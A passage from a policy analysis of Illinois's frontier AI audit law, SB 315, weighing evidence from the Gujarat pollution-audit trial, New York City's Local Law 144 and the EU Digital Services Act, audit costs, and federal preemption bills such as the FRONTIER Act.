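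Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the trial. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

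Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. An auditor could accept higher pay and still take a bribe if nobody rechecked its readings, and rechecks would be less effective if the auditor still relied on the plant to hire it again. Their data suggest that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but this evidence did not come from random assignment.

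Illinois has none of the four changes. It bans pay that depends on the audit's result, but auditors may still hope to be hired again, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

The trial supports the third premise only in part. The audit reports went to a regulator, and plants probably cut their emissions because they expected it to act on accurate readings. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the sampled plants at least once, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The trial is therefore evidence that honest findings change conduct when they reach an official who will punish violations, but it doesn't show that publication alone would have the same effect.

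How far this applies to AI is uncertain, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. A large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small testing firm in Surat. Smoke is also easier to recheck than a company's conduct. A second auditor could easily confirm the date on a safety test, but might disagree with the first about whether a manager really had the power to stop a release.

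Illinois could copy the payment arrangement with few administrative changes. Under the act as the General Assembly passed it, large developers already share the state's cost of administering the law through yearly fees. Legislators could have the state collect audit fees the same way and let the emergency management agency choose the auditors. Random assignment would require several qualified firms willing to audit any developer, and that may take some years.

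### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, relies much more on publication. An employer that uses certain software to score or select job applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, and must post a summary of the results. The main figure is the impact ratio. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

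The city sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act when their audits find a disparity. Job applicants are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with biased software, and employers are supposed to respond by choosing fairer tools.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job applicants could find the audit reports and notices for employers' hiring software. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

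These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, so two companies could use the same product and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a company that ignores the law from one that is exempt.

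The published reports looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), auditors said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Employers had a good reason to hide a bad audit, because publishing a low ratio could give evidence to a federal regulator or a rejected applicant, while the city's penalty was at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues could not prove from their data that employers were hiding bad results, but they knew of one employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8.

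In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. More than half (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less suspicious than the earlier result, though partly because an audit with dozens of ratios is counted if even one is low. Employers also seem to have lost interest, since the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

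A little evidence suggests that the law changed employers' conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the software even though the city was not enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether applicants were treated more fairly as a result.

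In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's finding that enforcement was "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations in the same group.

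The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and most never reached the right department. According to a summary of the findings reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

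The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the findings they describe are the Comptroller's.

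New York's biggest weakness was that employers could decide they were exempt. Illinois mostly avoids this by using thresholds for computing power and revenue. The state's emergency management agency must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed yearly disclosure statements, so anyone will be able to look for a missing audit. A developer could still understate its computing power, which outsiders can only estimate. Skipping or hiding an audit is riskier in Illinois than in New York because the penalties are much larger.

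Illinois also risks weak enforcement. The act requires state officials to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to review audit reports. The two state offices that receive an audit describing a serious breach could leave it unread.

### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement close to the Illinois one.

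The surrounding rules are tougher. An audit firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to adopt a report that says how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so. The platform may remove confidential passages from the public version, but the European Commission gets the full report. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

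Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and some contained negative conclusions. Auditors will therefore sometimes fail a client that chose and pays them, which the Gujarat results might have led readers to doubt. The number of failures they missed is much harder to estimate, because nobody rechecked a random sample of their work.

It is also hard to tell whether the audits improved the platforms, because every platform above the size threshold must have one, which leaves no comparison group, and the Commission was separately investigating several platforms at the same time. If the European system works better than New York's, the most likely reasons are that a regulator with real powers reads the full report and that the platform has to respond to it. Illinois requires neither, so a developer there can ignore its auditor's recommendations.

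| | Gujarat, trial group | New York City | EU platforms | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Employer | Platform | Developer |
| Who pays the auditor | Central pool | Employer | Platform | Developer |
| Routine rechecks of the auditor's work | Yes, 20% of readings | No | No | No |
| Who first decides whether the law applies | Regulator, from the plant's products and waste | Employer | European Commission | Developer, from computing power and revenue |
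| What the authority automatically receives | The audit report | Nothing | The full report | The redacted report |
| Duty to answer the auditor's recommendations | No | No | Yes | No |

The evidence supports the second premise under some conditions. Outsiders can find the gaps, but those the audited company chooses and pays often fail to report them. The third premise, as supporters usually state it, is weaker. Edly-Allen, the Illinois law's Senate sponsor, spoke of "setting clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety", in remarks published by Illinois Senate Democrats. The New York evidence suggests that transparency achieves little by itself, and the best evidence of changed conduct comes from a place where the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity.

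### What the audits cost

Brundage and colleagues' estimates for audits that also test models are the most useful cost figures for frontier developers. The table shows them alongside the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million.

| Depth of the audit | Estimated cost | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | $300,000–$600,000 | 0.06%–0.12% |
| Moderate | $1 million or more | 0.2% or more |
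| High or very high | Several million dollars a year; $5 million for illustration | 1% |

Even the smallest company the law covers could probably afford a moderate audit. An AI company with $500 million in sales may be losing far more than that, but the fee would still be tiny beside the cost of the computing that brought the company under the law.

Besides paying the audit fee, a developer will spend staff time finding records and answering questions, and its lawyers will want to review the draft. Each large developer must also pay an equal or proportional share of the state's administration costs, which could be substantial because few developers would divide the bill. If running the law cost $2 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would owe $400,000, about as much as a limited audit.

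Michigan's HB 4668 has no revenue threshold, so it could apply to a company with little revenue. Even then, a $1 million audit would cost at most 1% of what the company had recently spent on computing.

The Mackinac Center makes the broadest cost argument. It predicts that AI companies would leave Michigan and objects that the requirements would apply "regardless of whether anyone is actually harmed", but it does not estimate the cost of an audit. Its most striking example, that an ordinary spreadsheet would count as AI, concerns a separate criminal bill, HB 4667. Moving out of state would not help a company much under the Illinois law, which also covers developers based elsewhere.

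Supporters rarely quantify the benefits. According to PYMNTS, Didech, the Illinois law's House sponsor, said that "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" had already happened and that someone had used AI to attack a municipal water utility. He compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning. These are reasons to regulate AI, but he did not explain how a yearly compliance audit would have prevented either event.

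By a rough calculation that ignores deaths, a $1 million audit would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster at a developer by 0.1 percentage points. If that chance were 2% without the audit, the audit would need to remove a twentieth of the risk. If it were 0.01%, even an audit that eliminated the risk would cost more than it saved.

Nobody has reliable figures for the risk or for how much audits reduce it, so the fourth premise depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks the models are. Counting deaths would make the premise considerably easier to satisfy, but an audit that only checks a weak protocol might not reduce the risk at all.

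In Gujarat, a fee well below the cost of an audit was a sign that the auditor was not doing the work. The Illinois report does not have to disclose the fee, so readers will lack one of the simplest warnings that an audit was superficial.

### False comfort

A bad audit could do more harm than no audit if it makes people trust a developer too much. This has already begun to happen with the Illinois law, whose audit checks only compliance. PYMNTS wrongly reported that the law forces the largest companies to "prove their most powerful systems are safe" before release.

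New York's law had the same reception. Gerchick and colleagues quote 2023 news reports that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The audits could not support such a claim. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had resembled the known ones, the figure would have been 28%.

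Some other audits were worse because they used computer-generated random numbers as the applicants' scores, which did not show how the software treats real people. The rules allowed auditors to use test data when there was too little real data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Illinois gives its auditors similar freedom.

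Companies still presented the results as good news. One audit based entirely on test data showed every result in green on its dashboard. Another auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm described a tool as failing.

Governor Newsom also warned of "a false sense of security" when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but the warning was about the bill's scope, not audits. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he said smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

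An unreliable audit gives false comfort only if someone believes it, and in Gujarat hardly anyone did. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the old audits were unreliable, and officials reviewed them mostly as a formality. The main harm was that the regulator had no useful information. AI audits may be more convincing, because they will come from well-known firms and few readers will be able to judge the work. A legislator who believes that auditors have checked the models for safety may see less need for a stronger law.

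Illinois's act offers some protection against this, because a developer that advertised a compliance audit as proof that its models were safe might break the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act does not require the audit report to say that the auditor formed no view on safety. An auditor could say so voluntarily, but the developer's public summary could leave it out unless the omission made the summary misleading.

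According to PYMNTS, some of the advocates who helped shape the law want a later version to have outside experts judge whether a model is ready for release. A clean report would then mean roughly what the public already thinks it means, that the model is ready for release. The change would also require the subjective safety judgments that TechNet objects to, and they would come from auditors whom the developer still chooses and pays.

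## Federal law and the 2028 start date

Illinois developers have until 2028 to hire their first auditors, but Congress or a court could remove the requirement before then. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation can preempt, or override, conflicting state law. An executive order cannot do so by itself.

### The White House

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on a national policy framework for AI. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". The task force can only bring lawsuits, so to stop the Illinois audits it would have to persuade a judge that the state's law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI safety statute that could conflict with the Illinois law.

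The funding threat puts pressure on legislators rather than judges. It seems to have had little effect in Illinois, where the House passed SB 315 five months after the order with no votes against it. In June 2026, the law firm Goodwin wrote in *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* that the order had not yet displaced the states' approach to frontier AI.

The White House followed the order with legislative recommendations to Congress in March 2026. CSIS describes them as a lean outline of a "light-touch" national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. The recommendations have no legal force, and CSIS mentions no audit requirement among them. A further order in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

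### The bills in Congress

The Senate rejected one broad attempt at preemption in 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower approach on 4 June 2026, eight days after the Illinois House passed SB 315. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's office described the three laws as being "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

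The draft also required outside audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* traces to the Illinois bill, but its preemption clause drew opposition from both sides. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that the clause made it harmful on balance. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

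On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require two kinds of outside check. The first is a yearly compliance audit for any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Much of this clause matches the Illinois one word for word, including the ban on financial interests, the signed report and the 30-day deadline for publication. These thresholds would cover some companies that Illinois misses.

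The federal auditor would measure the developer only against the developer's own protocol, but a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for protocols. The bill would also give the auditor access to the developer's staff and systems, and the Under Secretary would receive unredacted copies of documents that developers publish with redactions. Illinois law does not explicitly provide for either.

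Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, report at least every six months, and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. For example, it would have to consider whether a released model's weak filter against biological weapons questions was good enough, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. The developer would have to answer the recommendations in writing. The developer would still choose its own assessor, but the government could revoke a bad assessor's licence.

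The Senate has been working on a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block unsafe releases. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published any text. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, which would not necessarily involve a private auditor.

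| Federal measure | Effect on the Illinois audit | Outside audits required? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | None directly; the task force can sue | No | Signed |
| March 2026 recommendations | Ask Congress to preempt state AI laws | None mentioned by CSIS | Advice to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Would probably suspend it for three years | Yes | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
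| FRONTIER Act | Would probably end it | Yes | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| Senate draft | Would override it | Unknown | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The next Congress will have almost a year to act before the Illinois audit duty begins.

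### Would the FRONTIER Act end the Illinois audit?

The federal bill would forbid states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" is ambiguous. Illinois could argue that its audit duty is not new if the state enacted it before the federal act. A developer would reply that a duty taking effect in 2028 is new, or that the word covers anything a state adds to the federal requirements.

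The sponsors clearly meant to cover Illinois. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the laws the clause is "aimed" at, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promises a uniform national standard for auditing. Courts start with the text and give a sponsor's summary limited weight, so Illinois could argue that the clause doesn't cover SB 315. It would probably lose, and Congress could settle the matter by deleting one word.

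The bill's ban on state laws would take effect on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to hire their first federal compliance auditor. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, a developer might not need one until June 2028. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

Some of the Illinois law would probably survive, since the federal bill's three areas do not include whistleblower protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the bill for lacking such protection itself. The Illinois attorney general could opt in to the federal scheme, receive the redacted audit reports, and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which SB 315 does not provide for.

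### Section 17 of the Illinois law

SB 315 has its own mechanism for avoiding duplicate rules. Under Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer may follow a federal rule in place of the state's, but the state must approve the rule beforehand. The emergency management agency, after consulting the attorney general, designates federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet four conditions:

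- The federal measure sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.
- It need not require reports to Illinois itself.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act.
- It requires large developers to undergo independent third-party audits, under requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

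Once the agency has designated a federal measure, a developer can declare that it intends to comply by meeting that measure. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal standards. If the developer violates those standards, it also violates the state act. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state rules. The agency must update its guidance if the federal measure stops meeting the conditions.

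Most of what the federal government has produced so far does not meet the audit condition. Section 17 mentions guidance documents, but agency guidance can normally only recommend actions, not require them. A federal guide that advised every developer to hire an auditor would probably not meet the condition, and neither would the voluntary scheme in the June order.

If Congress created a strict system of government testing, with 24-hour incident reporting and a power to block releases, but did not require outside audits or preempt state law, Illinois could not accept the federal system under Section 17. A developer would have to submit its models for federal testing and also follow the whole Illinois act, including the audit and the state incident reports. It could not use the stricter federal reporting rule in place of the Illinois one, because a federal measure must meet all the conditions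 before any part of it counts.

The audit condition calls for a federal audit of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", but Illinois's own audit does not cover the act's section on incident reporting. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit exactly might therefore not meet the condition. The agency could reasonably find the two audits substantially equivalent, but a cautious developer would want that decision before cancelling its Illinois audit.

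Enforcement is also uncertain. Section 17 makes breaching a designated federal standard a violation of the act, but such a breach is not among the specific failures listed in the act's penalty section. The attorney general might have to show that the same conduct was also one of the listed failures, such as a developer breaking its own protocol.

Section 17 sets out when Illinois officials may accept a federal substitute for the state audit. It does not limit Congress's power to preempt the audit, because a state cannot attach conditions to an act of Congress. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a federal law that expressly barred state audit requirements would override the Illinois duty even if it did not require a federal audit, and developers would not need to declare anything to the state. The Illinois statute would not be repealed, however, and could become enforceable again if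 Congress repealed the ban or the ban expired, as the three-year ban in the June draft would have.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has not legislated. SB 315 does not favour Illinois companies over others, which removes the easiest ground for a challenge. A challenger would have to argue that the law controls conduct in other states, or that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

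The text gives a challenger an argument because the audit clause applies to "a large frontier developer" without mentioning any connection to Illinois. Only the section on yearly disclosure statements is limited to developers that develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in the state. A court could avoid the problem by reading a connection to Illinois into the audit clause, since Illinois courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it. But a developer in San Francisco could use the same presumption to argue that the duty does not apply to it, because writing a protocol and hiring an auditor both happen in California. The state would reply that the company offers its models to people in Illinois.

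The best precedent for a challenger is *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017). The federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down Indiana's rules for out-of-state makers of vaping liquid, which controlled how their factories ran, including their contracts with outside security firms. A requirement to hire a certain kind of auditor looks rather similar.

The Supreme Court has since made such challenges harder. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid because of its effects in other states. A developer could still point out that California regulated pork sold within the state, while Illinois regulates how a company manages itself.

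The burden argument is weak, since even the smallest covered company could probably afford an audit and the harms the law addresses could happen in Illinois. It would be stronger if several states required audits by different methods, since a company would then pay repeatedly for the same inspection.

### Compelled publication

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. SB 315 requires a developer to publish its protocol, a summary of the audit and the auditor's report, which may criticize the company. Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, so the requirement is more likely to survive a challenge if these documents fit that description.

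A statement that a developer ran a safety test three weeks after release fits it well, but a developer's opinion of which risks are catastrophic, or an auditor's view that the developer's managers lack authority, fits less well. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California upheld an order blocking a rule that made online businesses report on the risk of their services exposing children to harmful content. The court objected that the state was making companies express opinions about speech. NetChoice, which brought the case, also opposed SB 315.

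Illinois could argue that its law concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and does not require companies to judge which lawful speech is harmful. The developer writes its own protocol and can publish a reply beside the auditor's report. The California ruling does not bind federal courts in Illinois, though they might find it persuasive.

This objection threatens publication more than the audit. The act allows courts to strike down one provision and keep the others, so a judge could block the duty to publish and leave the duty to hire an auditor. The developer might still have to send its redacted report to the state, but journalists and watchdog groups would lose access to it.

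### One state's audit across the country

An Illinois audit can work as a national one because a developer normally has a single protocol for its models, whoever uses them. If an auditor checks whether the company tested a model before release, the finding applies equally to customers in Chicago and Houston.

OpenAI's "reverse federalism" relies on this kind of effect, but the shared framework the company has endorsed does not include the audit. California and New York do not require an audit, so if a court blocked the Illinois clause, developers would have no state audit duty. Most of their other obligations would continue under those two states' laws.

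While the clause stands, other states can use the audit results. California also requires large developers to follow their own protocols, and its attorney general can seek penalties when they do not. If an Illinois auditor reported that a company had released a model before running a promised test, California's attorney general could read the report online and investigate the same failure under California law.
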